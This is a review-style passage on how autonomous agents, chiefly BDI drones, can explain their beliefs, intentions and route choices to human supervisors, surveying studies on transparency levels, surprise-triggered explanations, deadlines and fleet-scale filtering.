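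The beer robot also shows how a domain-level statement can go wrong. It tells its owner that the Department of Health does not allow more than 10 beers a day. In the program that Yan and colleagues print, the robot refuses only when the day's count is already above 10, so it hands over an eleventh beer before citing the limit. The message refers to the right check but misstates the rule, because a programmer wrote the sentence and the condition separately. An owner who counted the bottles could discover the error. A drone that reported "I turn back at 40%" when it checks the battery only once would mislead its supervisor in the same way.

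The prototype has other limitations. It works on logs loaded after a run, so it could not help during a flight. It cannot answer "why not" questions. It can show that an action failed, but not what in the environment caused the failure. When Yan and colleagues removed the step that opens the fridge, the log showed that taking the beer had failed, but the programmer had to work out that the door was shut. They have not yet tested the tool with users.

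### Attributing intentions to a system that stores none

A neural network trained by trial and error has no list of beliefs or goals to look up, so anyone who explains its behaviour in those terms is guessing. For example, someone who sees a cleaning robot stop and drive away may conclude that its battery is low and it wants to recharge, but that explanation may be wrong.

*Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) sets out a "ladder of intentions" that applies BDI concepts to any kind of agent. The designer's intentions are at the top, the executed action is at the bottom, and each level causes the one below. An observer can ask why the agent took an action, why it followed the policy that led to it, and why it put one desire ahead of another.

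Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues developed a method for the questions about policy that needs only recordings of the agent's behaviour:

1. Describe each recorded situation by a few simple statements, such as what the agent is holding.
2. Count how often the agent takes each action in each situation, and what situation follows.
3. Propose a desire, defined as a particular action in a particular kind of situation. The person who wants the explanation supplies this guess.
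4. From the counts, calculate the probability that the agent will go on to fulfil the desire from its present situation. This number is the strength of its "intention".

In symbols, the intention to fulfil desire d from situation s is

```
I_d(s) = sum over all paths from s to a situation where d can be fulfilled of
         P(path) × P(the agent then takes the desired action)
```

Suppose a neural network flew the search drone, and the recordings gave a probability of 0.7 that the drone would go on to sweep the river after reaching the mouth of the valley. The method would then assign a value of 0.7 to the drone's intention to sweep the river. The user also sets a threshold below which the method attributes no intention. With a threshold of 0.5, the answer to "what is it trying to do?" would be "sweep the river", but with a threshold of 0.8 there would be no answer. Lowering the threshold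 explains more of the behaviour but makes the explanations wrong more often, and the method measures both effects.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tried the method on agents that had learned to cook and serve soup in a computer game. When an agent stood in front of a finished pot with a dish in its hand, the method attributed to it an intention to serve the soup, with a strength of 0.505, just above the threshold of 0.5. In nearly half of such cases the agent did not serve the soup, often because its partner might have been fetching a dish too. An explanation that left out this strength would have made the intention seem much more certain than it was.

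The number lets us test the attribution as a forecast. If the agent sweeps the river on 30% of newly recorded flights from the same situation instead of 70%, the account is false. But an accurate forecast does not establish that the agent was aiming at anything. Montese notes that the score mixes how strongly an agent pursues an outcome with how easily the outcome comes about. A drone that a strong wind always carries downriver would score highly for "intending" to go there. Montese is working on a second score, the highest probability of fulfilling the desire that the agent could reach if it chose every action for that purpose. If the drone's score is far below this maximum, the drone could reach the river but is doing something else, whereas if both are low, the river is hard to reach.

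Someone would have to intervene to find out what the network responds to, for example by blocking the river in a simulation. The method cannot explain actions that never occurred in the recordings, and it depends on someone thinking of the right desire. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) uses the label "apparently unintentional" for behaviour that fits none of the proposed desires. A supervisor who saw that label on a drone's turn could not conclude that the turn was a malfunction, because it might fit a desire that nobody had proposed.

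Montese has also used the method with data from real driving. If a car brakes when another vehicle cuts in, the explanation might be that the car had a strong intention to avoid collisions and that stopping served that intention. The method can also identify undesirable behavior, such as ignoring stop signs. Explaining why the car put safety ahead of changing lanes is still work in progress.

### Language models as narrators

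A language model can turn almost any record into fluent sentences, which widens the gap between plausible and faithful explanations. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) fit a simple substitute model to an agent's behaviour, using only its observed states and actions. A language model then writes an explanation based on the substitute. Participants who read the explanations predicted the agent's next actions more accurately. This is useful to a supervisor, but the substitute could predict the same actions for different reasons. It would then go wrong in unfamiliar conditions, when the supervisor most needs it.

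A BDI agent can give the language model better material. Love and colleagues describe a system in which the model receives the agent's current "mind state" and the conversation so far, and answers questions in ordinary language. They object that similar systems for behaviour trees don't guarantee that the answer matches the controller's reasoning. In a user study they cite, people found such answers less understandable and less trustworthy than answers from fixed templates. Love and colleagues' own method gave more correct explanations than a language model and ran faster.

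Building the explanation from the agent's trace first seems to help. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) converts the trace into a structured, step-by-step report and a short narrative. These reports were substantially more faithful to the trace than those a language model wrote when simply asked for one. Giving a language model a formal vocabulary of mental states has had weaker results. In a small test in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025), it helped the model make contradictions explicit only some of the time.

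When a language model only words the explanation, its errors are fairly easy to detect, because each claim in the text should match a belief, goal or plan choice in the log. If the drone's log contains the six factors and the text adds that the river was the quickest route, the model has invented that reason. A program could check for this before the supervisor sees the message, or the display could avoid the problem by using templates instead of a language model.

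Checking an explanation against the log is not enough when a language model takes part in the decision. Agiollo and Omicini report proposals for "generative" BDI agents that use such models to manage beliefs, goals and intentions. Suppose a model chose between the drone's two routes. The log would show that both were available, that the model picked the river route, and perhaps a reason generated by the model. An explanation that repeated this reason would match the log, but the reason might not describe what produced the choice. Montese doubts that the link between such a model's inputs and outputs is dependable enough for explanations by purpose, and asks whether reliable ones are always possible.

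An engineer can still test the stated reason. If the model's explanation for choosing the river was that it covered more of the search area, the engineer can change the coverage figures to favour the road and run the model again several times, because its answers may vary. If the model keeps choosing the river, coverage was not the reason.

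## What a supervisor needs to know in a critical situation

Here, a situation is critical if the supervisor has little time, a wrong decision would have serious consequences, and the system has departed from what the supervisor expected. A search drone that suddenly turns away from the river while someone may be in the water meets all three conditions. When the drone's battery falls to 38% during a sweep, the supervisor may be surprised but usually has time to ask questions. If the drone is flying steadily towards a cable it has not detected, the supervisor has little time and the drone could be lost, but its behaviour looks normal. That situation is not critical by this definition, but it may be more dangerous because nothing prompts the supervisor to look.

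In a critical situation, the supervisor has time to read only a few words. Because an error could have serious consequences, those words should include any belief that would make the decision dangerous if it were false. They should also explain what has changed, since the situation departs from expectations. A designer therefore has to decide which facts the display should show at once, which can wait until the supervisor asks, and which to leave out.

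### The agent transparency model

Transparency is how much of its state, reasons and expectations a system shows its user, whether or not the user asks. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, divided this information into three levels for the US Army Research Laboratory. The levels match Endsley's three levels of situation awareness: perceiving, understanding and foreseeing. The drone's predictions in this table are invented:

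| Level | What the display shows | For the search drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | Searching this sector; flying along the river; sweep comes next; battery 62% |
| 2 | The reasoning behind the actions, and the constraints considered | River clear, seen by camera at 11:40; battery above 40% when the search began; no radio link to the operator |
| 3 | Predicted outcomes, chances of success or failure, and uncertainty | Sweep finishes between 12:25 and 12:35, with 35–45% of the battery left |

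Chen and colleagues list Rao and Georgeff's BDI framework among the foundations of their model. Its influence is clearest at level 1, which includes goals and intentions by name, but not beliefs. Some beliefs, such as the battery level, fit under "current state" at level 1, but the beliefs that made a plan available belong at level 2 because they constrain the agent's choice. A display could therefore show the drone's goals and intentions at level 1 and the context conditions it checked at level 2.

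A basic BDI agent has nothing that corresponds to Level 3. The drone's plans specify that a sweep follows the river flight, but not how long it will take or how likely it is to succeed. A programmer would have to add a model of flight time and battery use. This could be worth the effort, because a supervisor who has read that the battery will end between 35% and 45% is less likely to be alarmed at 38%.

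The transparency model borrows BDI vocabulary, but a system can follow the model without using a BDI agent. The army's own example, a robot that accompanies soldiers on foot, uses a different method of reasoning about goals. Sado and colleagues therefore overstate the connection when they write that the model depends on the BDI framework.

In Endsley's account, each level of awareness builds on the one below. Chen and colleagues treat their levels as separate kinds of information, and suggest that the proposed action and its predicted outcome may be enough when time is short. Leaving out level 2 would save reading time, but the agent's predictions depend on the same beliefs as its decision. If the camera has missed a cable, the drone will still predict that it will finish the sweep by 12:35, and a display without level 2 would hide the belief that the supervisor most needs to correct.

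### What extra information adds and costs

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews experiments from three military research programmes. It does not describe any of them as using a BDI agent. In one experiment, participants watched a virtual environment for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies for a squad. Each participant used four displays: level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, all three levels, and all three with added signs of uncertainty. Participants understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its future state better with all three levels than with the first two, and did not report a higher workload. Adding signs of uncertainty did not help further.

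None of the experiments in the review tested levels 1 and 3 without level 2, so they do not directly support the suggestion to skip level 2 in time-sensitive situations.

Another programme tested how much explanation to give. A planning agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes for a convoy of robotic vehicles. Some participants saw only the recommendation, others also saw a reason such as "Dense fog ahead", and others saw the reason with a time meant to show when the information had arrived, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour". When participants knew little about the alternative route, the reason alone appeared to make them less complacent, but adding the time removed this benefit. The review suggests that the time may have been ambiguous, since "1 hour" could be the age of the report or a forecast of when the fog would arrive.

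This result suggests that supervisors might misread the message "River clear, seen by camera at 11:40", which also includes a time. The wording makes clear that the camera saw the river at 11:40, but designers should still test whether a hurried supervisor reads it correctly. Designers could also use colour. Chen and colleagues describe a display that marked each source of information green, yellow or red for reliability, and treated older information as less reliable. When the task was demanding, performance dropped less among people who had these markings than among people who didn't.

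Extra information can also slow people down. More transparency did not lengthen response times in one study of an agent that proposed plans for several vehicles, but it did in a near-replication with a changed display. Results for workload also vary. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a dissertation on autonomous ships that avoid collisions, found that transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload.

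The best amount of detail may depend on how busy the person already is. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which online participants searched simulated buildings with a robot that advised them whether to wear light or heavy armour. The robot was right 70% of the time. It either reported whether gunmen were present, added a bar showing the level of danger, or added both the bar and seven thermal images. In data from 196 people, participants with a low workload usually became more likely to move to a high one as the information increased. Those already under a high workload were more likely to move to a low one with the report and bar than with the report alone, perhaps because the report alone left them more to work out. Their workload was most likely to stay high when they also saw the images.

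Akash and colleagues inferred workload from response times, but seven images take longer to look at even if the task is no harder. Their participants also had to accept or reject each recommendation, which a supervisor does not have to do. Their proposal to have software estimate a person's trust and workload during the task and adjust the level of detail accordingly is still relevant.

According to *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025), people who know a task well can often infer an agent's intent from its movements, while people new to it need reasons or predictions. The paper also recommends more explanation during planning and when uncertainty is high. In a critical situation, however, uncertainty is high when the supervisor has the least time to read. Some of the explaining can happen before the flight. If a briefing has explained that the drone checks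 its battery only when it begins a search, the display need not explain this when the battery is at 38%.

It is also hard to express how uncertain a prediction is, partly because people misjudge extreme probabilities. An increase from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but in odds it is a change from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues found the research on expressing uncertainty far from clear, but they recommend training and the use of ranges and graphics instead of single numerical probabilities. For military missions, they also advise stating the chance of success rather than failure, because people take more risks when a choice is framed as a loss. That advice might not suit a supervisor deciding whether to stop a drone, because "likely to finish the sweep" omits that the drone will come down in the river if it fails.

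### Status, progress and automatic messages

Archibald and colleagues worked out how a BDI agent could produce some of this information itself. Each task has a status label (pending, active, success or failure) and an identification number that links it to the resulting intention.

They also estimate how far an intention has progressed. Before the agent runs, software lists every possible trace through its goal-plan tree. During the run, progress is the position of the latest step divided by the length of the full trace:

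```
Full trace of the first plan:    event, plan 1, action 1, action 2
Agent has reached action 1:      3/4 = 75%

Action 1 fails, and the agent switches to plan 2.

Full trace of the second plan:   event, plan 2, action 3, action 4, action 5
Agent has reached plan 2:        2/5 = 40%
```

If progress falls from 75% to 40%, the supervisor can tell that a plan has failed and the agent is trying another, but not why. The percentage is based on steps rather than time. The search drone's trace has five steps: findPerson, searchBySector, chooseRoute, flyRiver and sweep. The drone is therefore at 80% as soon as it starts along the river, even if the sweep will take longer than everything before it. Other researchers estimate progress from the resources a task uses, but Archibald and colleagues point out that this requires knowledge of the task that can be hard to obtain.

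Their third addition is a set of rules for alerting a person. Each rule pairs a condition on the agent's beliefs with an event. When the condition holds, the agent adopts the event, unless it already has, and looks for a plan to handle it. In their example, a delivery drone with engine trouble lands and parks itself. The belief "parked" then activates a rule, and the resulting plan sends the drone's coordinates to a human teammate. One belief can activate several rules, and programmers can change the rules without rewriting the agent's other plans.

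A similar rule could help the search drone's supervisor. If the drone believed that its battery had fallen below 40% during a sweep, it could send the message "Battery 38%, continuing: limit applies only at start of search". However, no rule can make the drone warn its supervisor of a cable that the camera has missed.

Archibald and colleagues used model checking, in which software examines every state that a model can reach, to test a model of the delivery drone with 44 states and 44 transitions. They proved that:

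- a task in progress never has the label "pending";
- a completed intention always leads to the label "success", and a blocked one to "failure";
- there is always a path on which the progress estimates match the true values;
- an agent that believes it has parked will eventually adopt the event for notifying a person.

The last proof does not show that the message arrives, that the coordinates are correct or that anyone reads them. The word "eventually" also sets no time limit. Archibald and colleagues did not test the displayed information with users.

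### Surprise as a trigger

Rules like these require a programmer to decide in advance which events should trigger a message. A more general approach is to explain whatever is likely to surprise the person. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, tested this idea in an online survey about a kitchen robot. In their introductory example, a user asks the robot to put the used cups in the dishwasher, but it goes to the dishwasher first and leaves the cups on the table.

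The 33 participants, all from academic institutions, saw a still picture of the kitchen and read up to six descriptions of such incidents. They rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. In the 120 responses, each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). The analysis appears to treat several answers from the same person as independent, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

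Tripling the odds that people want an explanation less than triples the share who want one. If surprise entered the fitted model as a number from 1 to 5, the model implies that about 42% of people who were not surprised at all would want an explanation, rising to 71% at the second point on the scale and 89% at the midpoint. Surprise predicted whether people wanted an explanation, but many who were not very surprised still wanted one. Every incident involved an action that the researchers expected to seem odd, so the survey did not test how people feel about explanations of routine actions.

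Participants then rated six kinds of explanation for usefulness, again from 1 to 5. The drone's versions in this table are invented:

| Content | The drone's version | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Key context | The river is clear | 4.38 |
| Key context and a redundant action | The river is clear; I will sweep afterwards | 4.06 |
| Many current beliefs | The river is clear, the road is open, the battery is at 62% and the radio link is down | 3.88 |
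| Many current intentions | I am searching the sector, choosing a route, flying along the river and then sweeping | 3.34 |
| High-level goal | I am looking for the missing person | 1.59 |
| The action itself | I am flying along the river | 1.53 |

The two lowest-scoring kinds of explanation, the goal and the action, both give level 1 information in the transparency model. The participants already knew what the robot was doing, and they knew from the task descriptions what it was for. A supervisor who hasn't looked at the screen for ten minutes may need those facts, but describing odd behaviour to a supervisor who has already seen it doesn't explain it. This is another reason to doubt that an action and a predicted outcome are enough in an emergency.

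Wang and colleagues also wrote a simple surprise detector for BDI robots. For each action, the robot keeps a set of actions that the user would expect to come next:

```
if the next action is not in expected(current action):
    explain the next action
    add it to expected(current action)
```

The robot checks a plan when adopting it and explains a surprising action before performing it. Programmers can fill the sets beforehand with pairs of actions that often occur together, such as opening a door and going through it. They can also keep separate sets for different users, since someone who did not tell the robot to clean the kitchen may not know why it is going there.

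A second algorithm selects what to include. It collects the context conditions of the current intention and those above it, then looks for the next action that will change one of them. In the dishwasher example, this produces the belief that the door is closed and the robot's intention to open it. The method suits actions that prepare for something else. For the drone's river flight, it would state the conditions that the battery is above 40% and the river is clear, but not explain why the drone preferred the river to the road. Wang and colleagues have built a prototype in Jason with a simulated household robot.

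### From the kitchen to an emergency

The link between surprise and wanting an explanation probably holds outside the kitchen, and the preference for one relevant condition over a long list may too. Professionals who worked with underwater vehicles also rated brief reasons higher. The survey is weaker evidence about what a supervisor needs, because its participants had no deadline, nothing to lose and no way to intervene. Wang and colleagues cite a study closer to an emergency, which compared always explaining, explaining on request and never explaining in a virtual search-and-rescue task. In that study, well-timed explanations improved the team's performance.

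The detector would have three serious weaknesses in an emergency. First, it explains each unexpected pair of actions only once. If the drone leaves the river for the road because of gusts and explains the turn, it will not explain the same turn an hour later, even if a faulty sensor caused it.

Second, the detector looks for unexpected actions, but people may also be surprised when an expected action does not happen. A supervisor who thinks the drone should turn back at 38% is surprised when it keeps sweeping, but the detector does nothing because there is no new action to explain.

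Finally, an expected action can still be wrong. Flying along the river is normal for a drone, but it is dangerous if a cable crosses the river. If the drone explained only surprising actions, the supervisor would have no reason to question this one. When a mistake could have serious consequences, an agent should therefore show the belief on which safety depends, even when the action is expected.

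Designers can also ask people what they need before building a system. Taylor, Jay and colleagues (2022), in *Should AI Systems in Nuclear Facilities Explain Decisions the Way Humans Do?*, interviewed 16 people with a stake in nuclear robotics. According to Luckcuck and colleagues, the interviewers presented scenarios, asked what information people would want, and compared the answers with how people explain things to each other. Luckcuck and colleagues contrast this with studies that test explanations on users only after building the system. They recommend consulting everyone who will depend on the explanations, since an operator and a regulator may need different amounts of detail.

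*Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (2022) reports on a field exercise with KHG, a German nuclear emergency service. The responders' first requirement was robots that work reliably around the clock, which suggests that a good explanation would not make up for an unreliable robot. KHG's own robots had no autonomy, so the operators had to steer them, and sometimes a complicated arm, while working out what was going on around them. Autonomy could relieve operators of the steering. In one mission, a second robot gave the operator another view of the scene. Such a view could also help a supervisor check whether an agent's belief, such as "river clear", is true.

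### Explanations with a deadline

An explanation cannot help a supervisor decide whether to intervene if it arrives after the chance to intervene has passed. *In-time Explainability in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Alzetta, Giorgini and colleagues, proposes treating explanation as a real-time task, whose success depends on both its result and when it finishes. Missing a "soft" deadline makes a system perform worse, while missing a "hard" one counts as a failure and may have severe consequences.

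Standard BDI agents do not schedule their work around deadlines. Alzetta and colleagues want to give them a scheduler that can run the task with the earliest deadline first and reserve some processing time for tasks that arise irregularly, such as messages. They reject a design that puts a fast reactive layer beside an ordinary BDI layer, because the BDI layer could still miss deadlines. In their integrated design, the agent would always give a basic reason for its decision and add detail only if there was time. The time limit could also be part of the reason, as in "could not complete plan A safely in time, so switched to plan B".

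The proposal by Alzetta and colleagues is an untested research plan. They have not settled what the agent should do if it fails to produce an explanation in time, when a strict schedule leaves little room for a second attempt. They also point out that existing methods do not account for how long a conversation takes when the person needs several answers.

A BDI agent can look up its reasons quickly, and the supervisor usually needs longer to read and think, so computing time may not be the main difficulty. Suppose the drone is flying along the river at 10 metres per second, and the supervisor knows of a cable 200 metres ahead, which the drone will reach in 20 seconds. If the supervisor needs 5 seconds to read the message and 5 to decide, and the command takes 3 seconds to reach the drone and take effect, the message must appear within 7 seconds. A longer explanation takes more time to read,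 so it must appear even sooner.

The same limit applies when gusts force the drone to leave the river and head for the road. The available evidence supports dividing the information roughly like this:

| When to show it | Information | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At once | "Left river: strong gusts. Taking road, seen open at 11:50. Sweep ends about 12:40." | It covers the change, its cause, the belief on which the new route depends, and what comes next |
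| If the supervisor asks | The battery level and radio link; why the drone did not return to base; the camera image of the road | These help to check the decision but take longer to read |
| Not at all | That the drone is looking for a missing person; that it had to choose a route; its internal intention numbers | The supervisor already knows the first two and cannot use the third |

Exceptions will depend on the mission. If the battery is close to empty, the first message should include its level. A supervisor who has just taken over from a colleague may need to be told the goal. The drone can mention gusts in an explanation only if its program stores them as a belief.

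### Alerts by sight and touch

A supervisor can't watch the video while reading a message, but vibration can convey a warning without requiring them to look away. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this with 18 people who monitored a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone. After about ten seconds of normal travel, up to three other vehicles or drones approached. Participants reported how many there were, where they were and in what order they came.

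They did this with camera views alone, with a vibrating vest alone and with both. The vest buzzed for a second at a point that corresponded to each hazard's direction, and for the drone it also showed whether the hazard was above or below. Simple buzzes replaced an earlier design with sweeping vibrations, which had confused people when there were several hazards. After each trial, participants rated their own awareness. The score adds their understanding of the situation to the attention they had available, then subtracts the demands of the task:

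| Interface | Average awareness, car | Average awareness, drone |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 21.28 | 15.98 |
| Vest only | 23.69 | 21.52 |
| Cameras and vest | 25.45 | 21.52 |

Both interfaces with the vest scored significantly higher than cameras alone, but only the combination of cameras and vest did significantly better on the part of the score that measures understanding. Neither vest interface changed the reported workload. Monitoring the drone led to lower awareness and a higher workload than monitoring the car.

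Participants felt more aware with the vest alone, when the screens were off, than with four camera views. One likely reason is that the vest gave them the position of each hazard, which they otherwise had to find themselves. Another is that such ratings partly measure confidence, as earlier research cited in the paper suggests. Wang and colleagues analysed the ratings but not whether participants had identified the hazards correctly. Participants had unlimited time to answer and could not intervene, so the study does not show whether the vest would make overrides faster or better.

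The vest's alerts were also based on data from the simulation, which contained the location of every hazard. On a real drone, they would depend on the drone's own sensors, which can miss a hazard. Even a correct buzz conveys only that something is close and in which direction. It could direct the supervisor to the right camera view, but the screen would still have to show the drone's reason for turning.

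## Supervising many vehicles at once

An explanation that helps a supervisor with a single vehicle can do harm in a fleet. A supervisor with one drone can read that it left the river because of gusts, look at the camera image of the road and decide whether to let it continue. With ten drones in the valley, the same gusts may make several leave the river at once, and each will produce its own explanation. While the supervisor reads about one drone, nobody is watching the others, and one of them may need stopping.

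A fleet may also make decisions jointly. If two drones agree that one will search the river and the other the road, neither drone's own beliefs and goals fully explain the decision.

### How many drones one person can follow

Fan-out is an estimate, developed by Olsen and Wood, of how many robots one person can manage. Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024), in *Show Me What’s Wrong*, explain that it depends on how long a robot can go without attention (neglect time) and how long the person needs to deal with it (interaction time). In its simplest form:

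```
fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time
```

Suppose a search drone can fly for 60 seconds before it needs attention, and the supervisor takes 15 seconds to read its message and respond. The supervisor can then manage (60 + 15) / 15 = 5 drones. If a more detailed explanation adds five seconds of reading, the number falls to (60 + 20) / 20 = 4. These figures are optimistic because several drones may need attention at once. Later researchers included the time robots spend waiting for the supervisor and the time the supervisor takes to work out what is happening with the next robot, and their estimates of how many robots one person can manage were 36% to 67% lower.

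Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *FleetScape*, measured the effect of fleet size on six experienced drone pilots. Each pilot wore a headset that displayed a miniature 3D model of a city centre, and supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones as they inspected buildings. The pilots could reroute a drone or fly it themselves. Xu and colleagues paused each mission three times, hid the display and asked the pilots what was going on. These are the average results:

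| Measure | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Knowing why drones had stopped (part of the score above) | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.17 | 5.83 | 6.33 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Most of the loss came as fleets grew from five to ten drones, and it affected the pilots' knowledge of individual drones much more than their knowledge of the mission. Their strategies changed too. One pilot finished the smaller buildings first when using a small fleet, but concentrated on safety with a large one, taking over only when the autopilot could not solve a problem. A pilot who steps in only for such problems depends heavily on the software to identify them.

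These figures are rough because there were only six pilots and their scores varied widely. Output per drone may also have fallen simply because there were few points left to inspect, since 15 drones inspected about 480 of the 532 available. The drones were not BDI agents, and Xu and colleagues did not compare different explanations.

### Parsimony and the assistant agent

Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues (2021), in *The Quest of Parsimonious XAI* (explainable AI), looked for a way to give people fewer explanations without leaving out what matters. They define parsimony as a balance between simplicity and adequacy. An explanation is simple if it suits how much a person can process, and adequate if it contains all the information needed to understand the situation. The two conflict more as the fleet grows. One supervisor might manage the six factors in the search drone's full explanation, but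 ten such drones could produce 60 at once.

Their system, HAExA (Human-Agent Explainability Architecture), places another program, the assistant agent, between the drones and the person. In their version, the drones and the assistant are all BDI agents. An explanation passes through three steps:

1. **The drones generate raw explanations.** In a normal situation, a delivery drone reports its next step, for example that it is moving to package 1. If its plan has changed unexpectedly, it gives a contrastive explanation: it is moving towards package 2 instead of package 1 because another drone has delivered package 1.
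2. **The assistant adds missing context.** It receives reports from every drone, so it can find contradictions between them and notice problems that no single drone could detect. It can also turn a normal explanation into a contrastive one.
3. **The assistant filters the result.** It shortens, merges or discards explanations before the person sees them.

A drone produces a raw explanation only when its beliefs or intentions have changed enough. For beliefs, the test is:

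```
change = (current beliefs − old beliefs) ∪ (old beliefs − current beliefs)
explain if the number of items in change > threshold
```

This test counts changes without weighting them by importance. With a threshold of one, a drone that gained two trivial beliefs would report them, but a drone that lost only the belief that the river was clear would report nothing unless its intentions also changed. For a search mission, a programmer would have to give some beliefs more weight than others.

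Mualla and colleagues compare two kinds of filter. With a static filter, each drone attaches a priority to its explanation, and the assistant discards explanations below a fixed priority. This doesn't limit how many explanations the supervisor receives. If low battery has a high priority and ten drones run low at the same time, the supervisor receives ten explanations.

An adaptive filter responds to the number of explanations waiting. It has three thresholds, which the designers set by experiment:

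| Threshold exceeded | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Low | Shortens contrastive explanations to normal ones |
| Middle | Reduces the number of explanations |
| High | Does both |

When the supervisor's workload is heaviest, they would read only that a drone is moving towards package 2, not that it has given up on package 1. That saves reading time, but many things may be going wrong at such moments, and a supervisor is then most likely to wonder why a drone changed its plan.

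### Testing HAExA with ten delivery drones

Mualla and colleagues had already compared no explanations, detailed explanations and statically filtered ones. Explanations improved people's understanding, and people preferred more detail up to a point. The later experiment tested the adaptive filter and contrastive explanations on 90 volunteers, randomly divided into three groups of 30. All three groups watched the same videos of drones delivering packages. The last and busiest video lasted 90 seconds and showed 10 drones, 27 packages and nine unexpected events, such as a damaged package or a low battery.

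One group saw normal explanations with the static filter, another saw normal explanations with the adaptive filter, and the last saw both normal and contrastive explanations with the adaptive filter. Afterwards they answered questions on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the average scores for the six items on which the groups clearly differed:

| Item | Static filter | Adaptive filter | Adaptive filter and contrastive explanations |
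|---|---|---|---|
| Ten drones were not too much to follow | 1.67 | 2.33 | 2.63 |
| Watching once was enough to understand | 2.87 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| The simulation helped me understand how it works | 3.13 | 3.87 | 4.33 |
| My understanding of how it works | 3.23 | 3.77 | 4.23 |
| The explanation improved my understanding | 2.83 | 3.70 | 4.20 |
| The explanation of the last video had enough detail | 2.57 | 3.53 | 3.57 |

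The group with both the adaptive filter and contrastive explanations scored significantly higher than the static-filter group on all six items. The group with only the adaptive filter also scored higher than the static-filter group, but on three items: the help from the simulation, the improvement from the explanation, and the amount of detail. Adding contrastive explanations to the adaptive filter made no significant difference to any item.

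The experiment thus gives good evidence for combining contrastive explanations with an adaptive filter, but not for contrastive explanations alone, because no group saw them with a static filter. Mualla and colleagues recommend contrastive explanations for all cases, "with no fear of overwhelming the human". That goes too far, because the adaptive filter removes the contrastive part when there are too many messages, and the experiment did not test keeping it in.

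Even the best group leaned towards finding ten drones too many to follow. Participants also estimated how many problems had occurred across all the videos. There were 12, and the groups' average estimates were 3.3 with the static filter, 6.1 with the adaptive filter and 7.9 with both features. This order matches the ratings, although Mualla and colleagues did not report a significance test for the estimates. They noted that people seemed to overestimate their own understanding.

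No two groups differed significantly on any measure of trust. The wording of the questions may have contributed, since they asked about confidence in "the simulation tool", which participants could have taken to mean the software that produced the videos. Mualla and colleagues suggest that trust takes longer to develop than a short study allows.

The person in the system is called a human on the loop but only receives explanations and cannot change what the drones do. Participants did not have to choose between reading a message and dealing with another drone, which a real supervisor would have to do constantly.

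### Two events at once

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang found that people struggled even when only two drones needed attention. Their DroneResponse drones were not BDI agents. The display showed four drones on a map and their video in a side panel. In a preliminary exercise, 26 students watched recorded missions, and 83% could not understand or check all the events that happened at the same time.

The researchers then redesigned the display. A short message beside each drone's position gave the event and the drone's response, such as flying lower and slower because of mist. A larger box with details and video frames appeared only when the drone's confidence in its decision was below a set level. If a drone needed a person to take control, an icon blinked.

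They tested the new display with 78 crowd workers, who each watched one of five 90-second missions, and with seven people experienced with drones, who watched all five. The video froze after a drone had explained itself, and participants described what was happening. The crowd workers also answered multiple-choice questions about the mission and rated their workload:

| Mission | Share of the mission state perceived correctly | Median workload |
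|---|---|---|
| 1. A drone mistook an object for a person and tracked it | 23% | 66 |
| 2. A drone correctly detected mist | 62.5% | 72.5 |
| 3. One drone reported mist that was not there, and another found a person; minimal explanations | 39.5% | 86 |
| 4. The same two events; detailed explanations | 32% | 84.5 |
| 5. One drone needed manual control, and another changed its route | 49% | 74 |

Missions 3 and 4 give the most direct evidence about how the amount of detail in explanations affects awareness. With minimal explanations, 64% of the crowd workers were aware of both events and the drones' responses, compared with 48% with detailed explanations. In mission 4, only a quarter noticed that the drone had switched from searching to tracking. The difference between minimal and detailed explanations is plausible, but the groups were small and the paper reports no significance test.

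Participants could be aware of both events and still not notice that one of the reports was false. In mission 3, only two of the seven experts recognised that the reported mist was not there. Dividing attention between two events also made participants less likely to check the drones' videos. When there was only one event, more than 80% of the crowd workers said they had looked at the drone's video or wanted to. In missions 3 and 4, which had two events, about 20% said they had looked at both drones' videos.

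Checking the video did not always help, either. In mission 1, five of the seven experts accepted that the object was a person. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse, but every participant received explanations, so the study cannot show what people would have believed without them. The difference between 23% and 62.5% could also have arisen because missions 1 and 2 involved different events. Most complaints about not being able to recognise objects in the video came from people who had watched mission 1.

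From these results, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang derived several rules for displays:

- Give less detail when several drones report at once, and keep the detail for the decisions that matter most. A drone that begins tracking a possible victim deserves more explanation than one that has slowed down for rain.
- Limit an explanation to four critical pieces of information. Participants correctly reported about four details on average, however many events there were.
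- Rank explanations by how uncertain the decision is and how much harm it could do.
- Put the evidence beside the message, and encourage the supervisor to check it when the drone's confidence is low.
- Use icons and animation where possible, and avoid making people look back and forth between the map and the video.

The limit of four is a sensible starting point. It would rule out the search drone's six-factor explanation but allow the two-factor answer about the river and the road. However, people may be able to use more or fewer factors during a flight than they can recall after a video.

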